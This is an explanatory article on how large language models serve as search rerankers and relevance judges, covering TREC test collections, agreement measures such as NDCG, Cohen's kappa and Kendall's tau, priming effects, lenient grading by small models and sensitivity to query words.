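# Systematic biases of language models as relevance judges and rerankers

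## How language models rank and grade search results

A large language model is a neural network that can follow instructions in ordinary language after training on a great deal of text. Search systems use these models in two roles. A *reranker* reorders a short list of results before the user sees them. A *relevance judge* grades how well a result answers a query, so that engineers and researchers can compare search systems. Trained people used to do nearly all of this grading. In either role, factors unrelated to relevance, such as a passage's length or its place in the prompt, can affect the model's output. A consistent effect of this kind is a systematic bias. It changes what users read when the model reranks results, and which search systems appear better when the model grades them.

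### From a query to a ranked list

"What is the daily life of thai people" is a test query from the 2019 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. The collection searched for this query holds 8.8 million passages, far too many to put through a large model for every query, so search systems work in stages. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes the usual design as retrieve-then-rerank, in which a fast first search finds candidates and one or more slower models refine their order.

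BM25, the standard low-compute method, matches words. Each occurrence of a query word raises a passage's score, with diminishing returns. Rare words count for more than common ones, and matches in long passages count for less. For the Thai query, BM25 brings up passages that contain "Thai", "daily" and "life", whether or not they describe anybody's day, and it misses a passage about a morning in Bangkok that uses none of those words. Embedding methods can find that passage because they turn the query and passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists.

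The reranker then reorders the top 100 or 1,000 candidates, which can improve the ranking a lot. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) reports that BM25 alone scored 0.51 on the 2019 TREC queries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that GPT-4 raised this to 0.76 by reordering BM25's top 100. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline. The organisers merged the lists of two neural first-stage models and passed the top 1,000 candidates to RankQwen3-32B, a language-model reranker. On 22 queries with human grades, BM25 scored 0.35, the merged list 0.60 and the reranked list 0.65, so the reranker had less to add to this stronger first stage.

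### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise prompts

In *pointwise* prompting the model receives the query and a single passage:

> Query: what is the daily life of thai people. Passage: (text). Does the passage answer the query? Reply Yes or No.

Yes-or-No answers alone cannot rank a hundred passages, so the software also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer. A passage scores 1 + p(Yes) if the answer is Yes and 1 − p(No) if it is No, which places every Yes above every No and sorts the passages within each group. The method takes one call per passage. It works only if probabilities from separate prompts are comparable and the model's provider reveals them, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4 in 2023.

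*Pairwise* prompting avoids both requirements:

> Query: what is the daily life of thai people. Passage A: (text). Passage B: (text). Which passage is more relevant? Reply A or B.

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, show the model every pair of passages twice, swapping their order the second time. If both replies favour the same passage, it gets one point; if they conflict, each passage gets half a point. Comparing every pair among 100 passages takes 9,900 calls. A variant that needs fewer calls works like a bubble sort. The model compares neighbouring passages from the bottom of the list upwards, and the software swaps them whenever the lower one wins. If the comparisons are consistent, one pass moves the best passage to the top, and ten passes put the top ten in order. With FLAN-UL2, an open Google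 model with 20 billion parameters, ten passes scored 0.73 on the 2019 queries, close to GPT-4's 0.76.

*Listwise* prompting hands over many passages at once:

> Query: what is the daily life of thai people. Passage 1: (text). Passage 2: (text). … Passage 20: (text). Order these from most to least relevant. Reply with numbers only, for example 4 > 1 > 7.

When the list is too long for one prompt, the software slides a window over it from bottom to top. With eight passages, a window of four and a step of two, the model first orders places 5 to 8, then 3 to 6, then 1 to 4. The two best passages in each window enter the next one, so a good passage can climb from last place to first in one pass. The GPT-4 result above used 100 passages, a window of 20 and a step of 10, or about ten calls per query. With a step of 10, at most ten passages can move up out of each window, even if more than ten are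 good.

Listwise replies allow errors that Yes-or-No replies do not, such as leaving passages out of the ranking. Across 97 TREC queries, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* counted 153 cases in which GPT-3.5-turbo omitted passages. GPT-4 did so once, but refused to rank 11 times. The software added missing passages to the end of the list in their original order, so part of a ranking attributed to the model may repeat the order from the first search.

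### How a test collection is made

Researchers need an answer key to tell whether one ranking is better than another. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes TREC's version, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of search needs, and relevance labels that connect the two. Nobody can label 8.8 million passages for each query, so TREC uses *pooling*. Each team submits the ranked lists its systems produce, known as runs. The organisers merge the top few results of every run into one pool, and human assessors read only the pool. Unlabelled documents count as not relevant.

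The passage task of the 2019 Deep Learning track drew 37 runs from 11 groups, as Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020) report in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track*. The assessors labelled the top ten of every run. They then labelled at least 100 further passages per query, which a program chose by learning from the labels so far. NIST dropped queries with fewer than three relevant passages, and queries where so much was relevant that the labels could not be near complete. That left 43 queries. The assessors used four grades:

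- 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1, related: it is on the topic but gives no answer.
- 2, highly relevant: it gives some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material.
- 3, perfectly relevant: it is all about the query and holds the exact answer.

For measures that require yes-or-no labels, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. The track ran for five years, and much of the research on model judges reuses its labels. The counts below come from *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) and exclude labels that NIST copied automatically to near-duplicate passages.

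| Year | Passages | Queries | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.8 million | 43 | 5,158 | 1,601 | 1,804 | 697 |
| 2020 | 8.8 million | 54 | 7,780 | 1,940 | 1,020 | 646 |
| 2021 | 138 million | 53 | 4,338 | 3,063 | 2,341 | 1,086 |
| 2022 | 138 million | 76 | 12,892 | 6,192 | 3,053 | 1,385 |
| 2023 | 138 million | 82 | 11,618 | 3,774 | 1,942 | 1,544 |

### Three measures

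**NDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores one ranking against the labels. Divide each passage's grade by log₂(rank + 1) and add up the results to get the DCG. For passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order:

DCG = 3/log₂2 + 0/log₂3 + 2/log₂4 = 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.00

The best possible order is 3, 2, 0, which gives 3 + 2/1.585 + 0 = 4.26. NDCG is the actual score divided by the best possible score, 4.00/4.26 = 0.94. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results. Some software replaces the grade with 2^grade − 1, which widens the gap between high and low grades and gives an NDCG of 0.96 in this example.

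**Cohen's κ** compares two sets of labels for the same passages. Suppose that a person and a model each label 100 passages:

| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: relevant | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Person: not relevant | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The model and the person agree on 75 of the 100 passages. If both assigned the same totals at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.56 of them. κ is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.75 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.43. The correction matters because most passages in a pool are irrelevant. A model that always answered "not relevant" would agree with this person on 70 passages but get a κ of 0. Swapping the two disagreement counts, 10 and 15, leaves κ unchanged, so κ alone doesn't show whether a judge is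 generous or strict.

**Kendall's τ** compares two orderings, usually of whole search systems under two sets of labels. Among n systems there are P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If D of them come out in opposite order and there are no ties, then P − D pairs agree, and

τ = ((P − D) − D)/P = 1 − 2D/P

Kendall's τ is 1 minus twice the share of system pairs that swap order. Four systems make six pairs, so a single swap gives 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Craswell and colleagues warn that τ can overstate agreement, because TREC runs tend to include some very good systems and some very poor ones, and those two groups keep their order under almost any labels. They therefore also report the largest fall in rank by any one system.

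### Models take over the grading

Human labels are slow and expensive to produce. In TREC's eighth round, labeling more than 86,000 documents for 50 search needs took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000 (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*).

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Microsoft has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022 for most of Bing's offline metrics, which are computed from stored queries and labels, without live users. The company chose its prompt by comparing the model's labels with ratings from the people who had typed the queries, and it has people relabel a sample every week as a check. Bing's own prompt is private, but the team also tested 32 versions of a similar one, using an in-house GPT-4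 and 3,000 labelled pairs from a 2004 TREC collection. Asking the model to score topical match and trustworthiness separately before the final grade helped most, raising agreement with the human labels (κ) by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered κ by 0.04.

Microsoft did not release software for its method. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt it as an open-source tool around OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the tool has become a common reference point for model judges. Its pointwise prompt contains the query, one passage and the four grades, in nearly the wording that NIST's assessors had. The model must consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent and how trustworthy it is, weigh these factors, and output one whole number without giving its reasoning. Trustworthiness does not appear in NIST's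 grades, and the prompt does not define it, so its meaning and weight are left to the model.

On the 2019 data, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human ones at a κ of 0.50 on the yes-or-no scale. The two sets of labels ranked the 36 runs with a τ of 0.89, meaning that about 34 of the 630 pairs of runs swapped order. In one disagreement, on the Thai query, a NIST assessor gave a 3 to a passage about the stripes and colours of the Thai flag, and GPT-4o gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o's grade. They had tested the prompt only on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) later ran it unchanged on other models, large and small.

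The first large trial of a language model as a relevance judge in a live evaluation took place at the TREC 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track, where systems search for passages and then write answers from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports that UMBRELA graded pooled results for all 301 queries, while NIST's assessors graded 27 by the traditional method. For other queries, the assessors either saw only the passages UMBRELA had not rejected or edited its grades. The organisers drew new queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, to lower the risk that the labels were in a model's training data. They also loosened the top grade, so a 3 from 2024 is not equivalent to a 3 from 2019: it required "a partial or complete answer", while the 2019 scale required the exact answer.

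The 2025 track moved to grades from 0 to 4, based on how many parts of a long, many-sided query a passage covers. Several models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Thinking 32B, now do the automatic grading together. Their prompt also requires them to deduct one grade for unrelated extra material and two for a lot of it. The published scale for human assessors does not include this deduction.

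### One prediction put to two uses

The pointwise reranking prompt and the UMBRELA prompt are hard to tell apart. Both supply a query and a passage and request an estimate of relevance, which is used to sort results in reranking and as ground truth in evaluation. Soboroff argues that the two tasks are the same, because a search system and a human assessor both predict which documents are relevant. The assessor does this by judging whether they would use a document in a hypothetical report. Evaluation treats one set of predictions as true and measures the other against it, but a researcher could use the same arithmetic to score the assessor against the system. Soboroff adds that if a model really were a good assessor, it would make sense to use it as the search system. The only reason people do not fill that role is that they cannot read millions of documents per query.

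Meng and colleagues tested whether existing rerankers could serve as judges. In one set-up, they ran six rerankers on all five years of the Deep Learning track and used each reranker's "true" or "false" output for a passage directly as the relevance label. These labels agreed with NIST's assessors at least as well as UMBRELA's did in roughly 40% of comparisons, and ranked systems at least as well in about half. The strongest judges were versions of Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its 7-billion-parameter version reached a κ of 0.425 on the 2022 data, against UMBRELA's 0.421. monoT5, an older and mostly smaller family, scored only 0.24 to 0.28 on the same data.

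Soboroff allows that a judge can be more than another ranker if it has information that the systems under test lack, such as human labels for the test queries. A model given only a prompt has no such advantage. In the 2025 RAG track, one Qwen3 model reordered the passages in the organisers' baseline and another helped to grade them.

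## What counts as a bias when human assessors disagree

Researchers need a reference to call a relevance judge biased, and they usually use human labels. But people often grade the same passage differently for the same query, so a gap between a model and an assessor can come from either one. The word "bias" therefore covers both cases, which need separate tests.

### Departure and sensitivity

One kind of bias is *departure*, in which the model's grades differ from human grades in a consistent direction. If a person gives passage i the grade hᵢ and the model gives it mᵢ, departure is the average of mᵢ − hᵢ over many passages. A positive departure means the model is lenient. A model that grades half the passages one step too high and the other half one step too low makes many errors, but its departure is zero.

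Bias can also mean *sensitivity*, where a model's verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the passage's place in the prompt. Sensitivity is the average of mᵢ(A) − mᵢ(B), where mᵢ(A) and mᵢ(B) are the same model's verdicts on the same passage under conditions A and B. The calculation does not use human grades.

A judge can fail either test and pass the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had models grade passages in batches, using ten queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track. The last passages in each batch all had a 2 from NIST's assessor. The passages before them were either all 3s or all 0s. NIST's scale describes each passage by itself, so the earlier passages should make no difference. These are GPT-3.5's average grades for the last four passages on four of the queries, over 20 random draws each:

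| Query | After four 3s | After four 0s | Sensitivity | Departure from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia | 1.71 | 2.41 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| what is the daily life of thai people | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 | −1.26 |
| how long is life cycle of flea | 1.01 | 1.85 | 0.84 | −0.57 |
| medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation | 1.84 | 1.80 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

On the legionella query, the model's grades varied by 0.70 depending on the earlier passages, but their average almost matched the assessor's grade. On the Thai query, the earlier passages had no effect, but the model graded more than a full step below the assessor. On the flea query, the model's grades both changed with the earlier passages and differed from the assessor's. On the Medicare query, both the effect of the earlier passages and the gap from the assessor's grade were small.

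The departure test depends on the quality of the human labels. The sensitivity test requires someone to decide what is irrelevant, which can be arguable. For example, a reader who has just seen three complete answers may have little use for a fourth, so a judge of usefulness to that reader should consider the earlier passages. Those passages are irrelevant here only because the grading scale applies to each passage separately.

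### Random error and difference of opinion

Random error has no consistent direction, so averaging reduces it. If single grades have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average error over 100 passages is typically about 0.1, and over 10,000 passages about 0.01. A judge that adds 0.2 to every grade still inflates the average by 0.2 over 10,000 passages. Thomas and colleagues note that if human labellers systematically misunderstand what searchers need, more labels will not help.

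The same influence can cause random or systematic error, depending on how researchers run the judge. Thomas and colleagues found that simple paraphrases of a prompt changed a model's performance unpredictably. This variation is random error across many paraphrases, but if researchers label a test collection with a single prompt, that prompt's quirks affect every label and the error is systematic.

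A legitimate difference of opinion is harder to tell from bias. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new annotators regrade passages from the 2019 track and write down how they interpreted each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect in the future. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types linked to cerebral palsy, and rejected nearly every passage. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators required an exact distance or travel time for the top grade, but they disagreed about weaker passages. One accepted information about the cost of the journey, while the other required at least the airport's position relative to Paris. Both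 readings of each query are reasonable, and agreement was close to chance.

Thomas and colleagues would settle such cases by reserving the term "gold" for labels from the person who had the need behind the query. Other assessors, human or machine, can at best match those labels. The 2019 queries came from Bing's logs and the people who typed them did not grade the results, so each NIST label is an assessor's guess at what someone else wanted. Soboroff notes that relevance also varies with the individual, the time and the context.

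A model's disagreement with the assessor on a single query is therefore weak evidence of bias. On the Thai query, all four of the models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged below the assessor's 2 in every condition. The models may share a fault, or this assessor may have been unusually generous, as the grade of 3 for a passage about the Thai flag suggests. If the same disagreement appeared across many queries with different assessors, one person's reading could not explain it.

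### How far people disagree

The standard evidence on human disagreement comes from Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. For 48 search needs from the fourth TREC, NIST had the original assessor and two others judge documents independently, drawing on 14 people in all. In the best-known result, quoted by Cormack and Grossman (2017) in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Voorhees put the practical upper limit for a search system at 65% precision and 65% recall, because people agree with one another only to that degree. If one assessor's choices were a search result and another's were the answer key, about 65% of the chosen documents would be correct, and they would include about 65% of the correct ones. Two equally long lists with that much in common share about 48% of the documents that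 appear on either.

When Voorhees scored the same search systems' runs with different combinations of the assessors' judgments, the systems' absolute scores changed but their rankings barely did. The average Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings was 0.938, so only about 3% of system pairs swapped order. According to NIST's summary, the rankings were also stable with other sets of queries, other measures and other kinds of assessors.

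Those search needs came with written descriptions of what the person wanted, and assessors chose only between relevant and not relevant. The 2019 track gave its assessors four grades and short queries without descriptions. To test whether the result still held, Parry and colleagues assigned each of the 43 queries to two of eight retrieval researchers, who worked from NIST's definitions of the grades. On the yes-or-no scale, the researchers agreed with NIST at a κ of about 0.3, and with each other at 0.34 to 0.47. With all four grades, agreement with NIST fell to between 0.11 and 0.19.

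GPT-4o's κ of 0.50 with NIST on the same track is higher than this, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different mixes of passages. The researchers regraded every passage NIST had graded 1 or higher but only a sample of the 0s, so they saw fewer of the plainly irrelevant passages that are easy to agree on. They also weren't trained NIST assessors.

Despite the low κ, resampling mixtures of old and new labels left the overall order of systems nearly intact, with an average τ of 0.897 against the official ranking. Word-matching systems mostly kept their places, while rerankers built on language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. The system that used GPT-4o to rerank BM25's results fell significantly. Human disagreement therefore affected comparisons among some of the strongest systems.

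Parry and colleagues also treated the new annotators as rerankers, sorting passages by their grades and scoring the ranking against NIST's labels. Sorting by the average of two annotators' grades gave an NDCG@10 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the best rerankers on this collection. A system that scored well above 0.81 might have learned the 2019 assessors' preferences rather than become better at search.

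### Order effects in people and models

People also fail the sensitivity test. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) found that assessors who first saw items of low relevance graded later items higher than those who first saw moderately or highly relevant ones. In this effect, called *threshold priming*, the early items shift the standard a person applies to the rest. *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) likewise reported an experiment in which people changed how they judged relevance according to the share of good results in front of them. Early items can also have the opposite effect, known as anchoring. Chen and colleagues cite another human study in which a highly relevant first document raised the grade of the second.

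Chen and colleagues designed their batches to test models for the same effect. The figures below are averages over their ten queries. A positive number means that the model graded the same passages higher after irrelevant passages than after perfectly relevant ones, as Scholer's assessors tended to.

| Model | 4 earlier, 4 graded | 4 earlier, 8 graded | 8 earlier, 8 graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
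| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, showed the largest effect in every column. With eight earlier passages, its grades shifted by more than three quarters of a grade on a scale with only three steps. The larger Llama model showed no overall effect with four earlier passages and eight to grade, and a slight, barely significant reversal in the longest batches. The effect also varied by query. On the Medicare query, GPT-4o graded passages lower after irrelevant ones in two of the three set-ups.

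These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. The batches were also extreme, since real search results rarely begin with eight perfect or eight useless passages. A later study, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), measures priming as the absolute difference between the two conditions. This measure ignores the direction of the effect, so it would count Llama's reversal as priming.

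UMBRELA avoids this effect because each of its prompts holds one passage. Grading in batches costs less, and it need not give worse results if it is repeated. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) reports that, on a legal search task, going from one call to 15 raised GPT-4o's NDCG@10 from 0.438 to 0.513 with batches, but only from 0.449 to 0.468 with single passages. If a passage has different neighbours in each call, priming raises its grade in some calls and lowers it in others, so averaging the grades removes much of the effect.

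### How closely models match people

Good models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Thomas and colleagues found language models as accurate as human labellers. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested several open and proprietary models on short passages, and the best agreed with human judges about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier research. The choice of model still matters. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, DeepSeek V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse, and smaller models did worse still.

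Models can agree with human assessors at similar rates but differ from them in opposite directions. The models that Alaofi and colleagues tested called passages relevant more often than people did, whereas GPT-4, with one of the prompts Thomas and colleagues used, did so less often than TREC's assessors. The size of the difference can also change with the data. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to judge whether captions matched images and found it close to, but not interchangeable with, an extra human annotator. On a different image collection, o3 was stricter and rejected about a third of the matches that a human expert accepted.

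For comparing search systems, researchers usually report τ. At the TREC 2024 RAG track, the organisers found a τ of 0.89 between the system rankings from UMBRELA's labels and those from NIST's, and concluded that the automatic labels could replace manual ones for measuring how well a run performs. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated it for the strongest systems:

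| Systems compared | τ | Pairs that swap order |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The system that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth under NIST's labels, and NIST's first came sixth under UMBRELA's. The τ over all 75 systems hides these differences because, as Craswell and colleagues noted, weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones. Suppose a judge ranks five excellent systems and 15 poor ones, ordering the excellent ones at random but making no other mistakes. Only ten of the 190 pairs are between excellent systems, and the judge will get about five of those wrong, so τ will be about 1 − 2 × 5/190 = 0.95.

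The 2024 track has the same pattern. Its 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and a τ of 0.89 means that about 153 of them swapped order. The top 20 systems form only 190 pairs, 7% of the pairs, but their τ of 0.51 implies about 47 swaps, 30% of all swaps. A researcher who wants to show that a new method beats the best existing one needs the comparisons among the top systems to be right.

However, the model accounts for only part of the fall to 0.51. Closely matched systems are hard for any judge to rank, NIST graded only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences may be statistical noise. We could measure how closely two people agree about the top 20 by collecting a second set of human labels for the same queries. The τ between the two human rankings might also be well below 0.89, given how much the strongest rerankers moved when Parry and colleagues changed the human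 labels.

In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) compared NIST's labels for the five years of the Deep Learning track with GPT-4's labels for other queries from the same years. Among pairs of systems with no significant difference under the human labels, between 36% and 72% differed significantly under GPT-4's labels, depending on the year and the measure, even with equal numbers of queries. Some of this comes from the design, because two groups of human assessors working on different queries would not always find the same differences either. With all of GPT-4's queries, about three to eight times as many as the human assessors had, the rate was 54% to 94%. More queries make a test more sensitive both to small real differences that the human sample missed and to any steady preference that the judge has for one system's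 results.

Rankings can also agree when the labels behind them do not. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which the system rankings matched perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the measure. The paper recommends checking agreement on both rankings and labels.

### Right for the right reason

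Two judges can give a document the same label because of different sentences in it. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, checked for this with a Wikipedia collection from 2009 and 2010 in which human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text and nothing else. In one part of the experiment, three small models labelled whole documents as relevant or not. In the other, which used a separate prompt, models saw six worked examples and then extracted the relevant text from documents that people had already found relevant.

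On whole documents, the models departed from the assessors in opposite directions. The figures here are for the 2009 queries, and the irrelevant documents are ones that search systems had ranked in the top 100:

| Model | Correct on relevant documents | Correct on irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 81% |

The extraction test compares the model's selection with the human highlights character by character. Precision is the share of the model's selection that the assessor had also highlighted, and recall is the share of the assessor's highlights that the model found. With the examples that suited it best, Llama had 71% recall on the 2009 queries but only 52% precision. It reached that recall partly by selecting more than half of the document in about four cases out of five. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective, with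 72% recall and 62% precision on one set of examples. Its precision, averaged by query, was 62% when the relevant text formed a single block and 50% when it was scattered over several places.

This is good evidence that a correct label does not guarantee that a model has located the right text, but weaker evidence about the reasons for the label. Each model extracted text under a different prompt, and many of the documents were ones GPT-4.1-mini would have rejected, so a poor selection may reflect weak extraction rather than a bad reason for a verdict. Saha and colleagues also did not measure how well two people's highlights would match. People who cannot agree on a distance to Paris would probably not highlight the same sentences, so there is no clear human benchmark for the 62% precision. The models were small, and larger ones may do better. On the hardest cases, GPT-4o-mini, the strictest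 of the three on whole documents, reached 15% to 25% precision, roughly two to three times GPT-4.1-mini's very low precision.

### Are human biases a defence of the model?

Human assessors disagree, make mistakes and are influenced by what they have just read, so one might conclude that biases in models are nothing new and that test collections have remained useful despite human ones. There is also direct evidence for trusting models over people in some cases. In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments on the TREC Podcast Track*, five models regraded two-minute segments of podcast transcripts, and human experts then reviewed a small set of segments on which the models and TREC's assessors disagreed most. The experts sided with the models more often than with the assessors. But assessors' mistakes are especially likely to turn up among the largest disagreements, so the result does not carry over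 to ordinary segments.

Voorhees found that rankings were stable when different people did the grading, which does not show that they are stable when one model grades every query. Suppose two search systems are equally good, but system X returns longer passages. Each assessor's preference about length shifts X's NDCG relative to the other system's on the queries that assessor grades. If the shifts are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 14 assessors with equal shares of the queries leave a typical error of 0.05/√14, or 0.013. A single model that raises X's relative NDCG by 0.05 leaves an error of 0.05, whether it grades 27 queries or 301. Adding queries reduces the random noise but not this error, so with enough queries X's false lead becomes statistically significant.

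Averaging cancels only part of the error in human judgments, because biases that assessors share remain. These include threshold priming and, in many settings, a preference for longer text. NIST also usually assigns one assessor to each query, so an unusual interpretation of the query affects every system's score on it. Voorhees's result shows that the error that remained after averaging was small for the systems of the time, not that human labels are unbiased.

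Adding more models averages out errors only if the models err differently. Faggioli and colleagues warned in 2023 that the models' judgments may be highly correlated because many of them learn from very similar web text, and suggested training them on different data. Dietz and colleagues list the loss of varied opinion among the main risks of automatic grading. Chen and colleagues' results fit that concern, since in the shortest batches all four models, from two companies, shifted in the same direction on average.

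A model judge's preferences may also be linked to the systems under test, because a reranker based on the same or a similar model can share them. Clarke and Dietz found in a simulation that agreement with human labels fell further when every system used the judge as its last reranker. Human assessors' preferences have no such built-in link, and where they are independent of the systems, they mostly add noise to comparisons rather than shifting them in one direction, as a shared model preference does.

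An assessor who has read four perfect passages cannot grade the fifth as if they had not, but a model can grade it in separate prompts, with and without the other four. Researchers can therefore measure how the earlier passages change the model's grades, and can do this for thousands of passages.

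## Generous grades and the pull of query words

Researchers measure a judge's leniency in two ways. The *overrate ratio* is the share of passages that get a higher label from the model than from the assessor. The *mean signed difference* is the departure defined above, model minus human. Here are five invented passages:

| Passage | Human | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 |
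| B | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The model overrates two of the five passages and underrates one, so the overrate ratio is 40% and the underrate ratio is 20%. The mean signed difference is (1 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 1)/5 = +0.4. Unlike the mean, the ratios don't reflect the size of an error. The results also depend on the scale. On a yes-or-no scale, where 2 and 3 count as relevant, only passage B is still overrated, so the overrate ratio falls to 20%.

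### Overrating by small models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured leniency in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks with variants of the UMBRELA prompt. These are the results on the four-grade scale, compared with NIST's labels:

| Model | Overrated, 2019 | Underrated, 2019 | Mean difference, 2019 | Overrated, 2020 | Underrated, 2020 | Mean difference, 2020 |
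|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 12% | +0.56 | 51% | 8% | +0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 8% | +0.74 | 67% | 5% | +0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 10% | +0.56 | 55% | 7% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47% | 10% | +0.46 | 45% | 7% | +0.52 |

Most of the errors were moderate. The models rarely gave a 3 to a passage that NIST had graded 0, but they often gave it a 1 or a 2. When the models were limited to answering yes or no, overrating fell to between 19% and 45%.

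These ratios partly reflect the distribution of human grades. More than half of the 2019 passages have a human grade of 0, which a judge cannot underrate. Given NIST's grade counts for that year, a judge that picked each of the four grades at random, equally often, would overrate 55% of the passages, underrate 20% and have a mean difference of +0.71. The four models did only slightly better than chance, with a κ between 0.09 and 0.24 against NIST on the four grades. Some of their overrating may therefore come from a poor ability to tell the grades apart rather than a tendency to give higher grades.

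Yu and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model assigned to the label it gave. On average, the models were about as confident when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they did so correctly, so having a person check the low-probability labels would probably catch few of these errors. On the 2019 data, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it was correct and 0.989 when it was wrong. The widest gap was Llama's on the 2020 data, 0.908 when correct and 0.870 when wrong. Confidence was similarly high when the models chose between two passages and then contradicted themselves after the order was swapped.

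Yu and colleagues conclude that overrating is a systematic bias, not random fluctuation. High confidence supports part of this conclusion, since a model that assigns 98% probability to a label will nearly always choose that label again. But average confidence can be high even if the model was unsure about a small group of its errors, so low confidence might still help identify some mistakes.

### Three sentences about goldfish

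To find out what raises a grade, Yu and colleagues took passages that both NIST and the model had labelled not relevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three different sentences:

- **An answer without the query's words.** The sentence explains that "these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size" throughout their lives. (Cyprinids are the carp family.)
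- **The query's words without an answer.** The sentence presents "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of how words are grouped in text.
- **The bare query.** The sentence is just "do goldfish grow".

A passage with an answer buried in unrelated text should get a 2 on NIST's scale. The other two additions contain no information about goldfish, so those passages should still get a 0.

When the answer was added, most models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret the rarity of 3s as a sign that the models fail to recognise meaning without matching words. However, the scale reserves 3 for passages that are entirely about the query, so only the 1s are clearly too low.

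Query words raised some models' grades even when the passage contained no answer. Gemma graded such passages about as high as ones that contained an answer, while Qwen mostly gave them a 0. The effect was strongest when an irrelevant passage began with the query itself. Gemma gave most of these passages a 3, but Mistral and Qwen were largely unaffected.

The second and third sentences share the same main words, so matching words cannot be the whole explanation. On real web pages, a question at the top of a passage is often a heading with the answer below it, and a model may have learned to treat such a question as a sign that the answer follows. The sentence about word grouping, by contrast, shows that the passage is not about goldfish. The tests also show a strong form of the effect, because they put the inserted text at the beginning of the passage, where earlier research had found it has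 the most influence.

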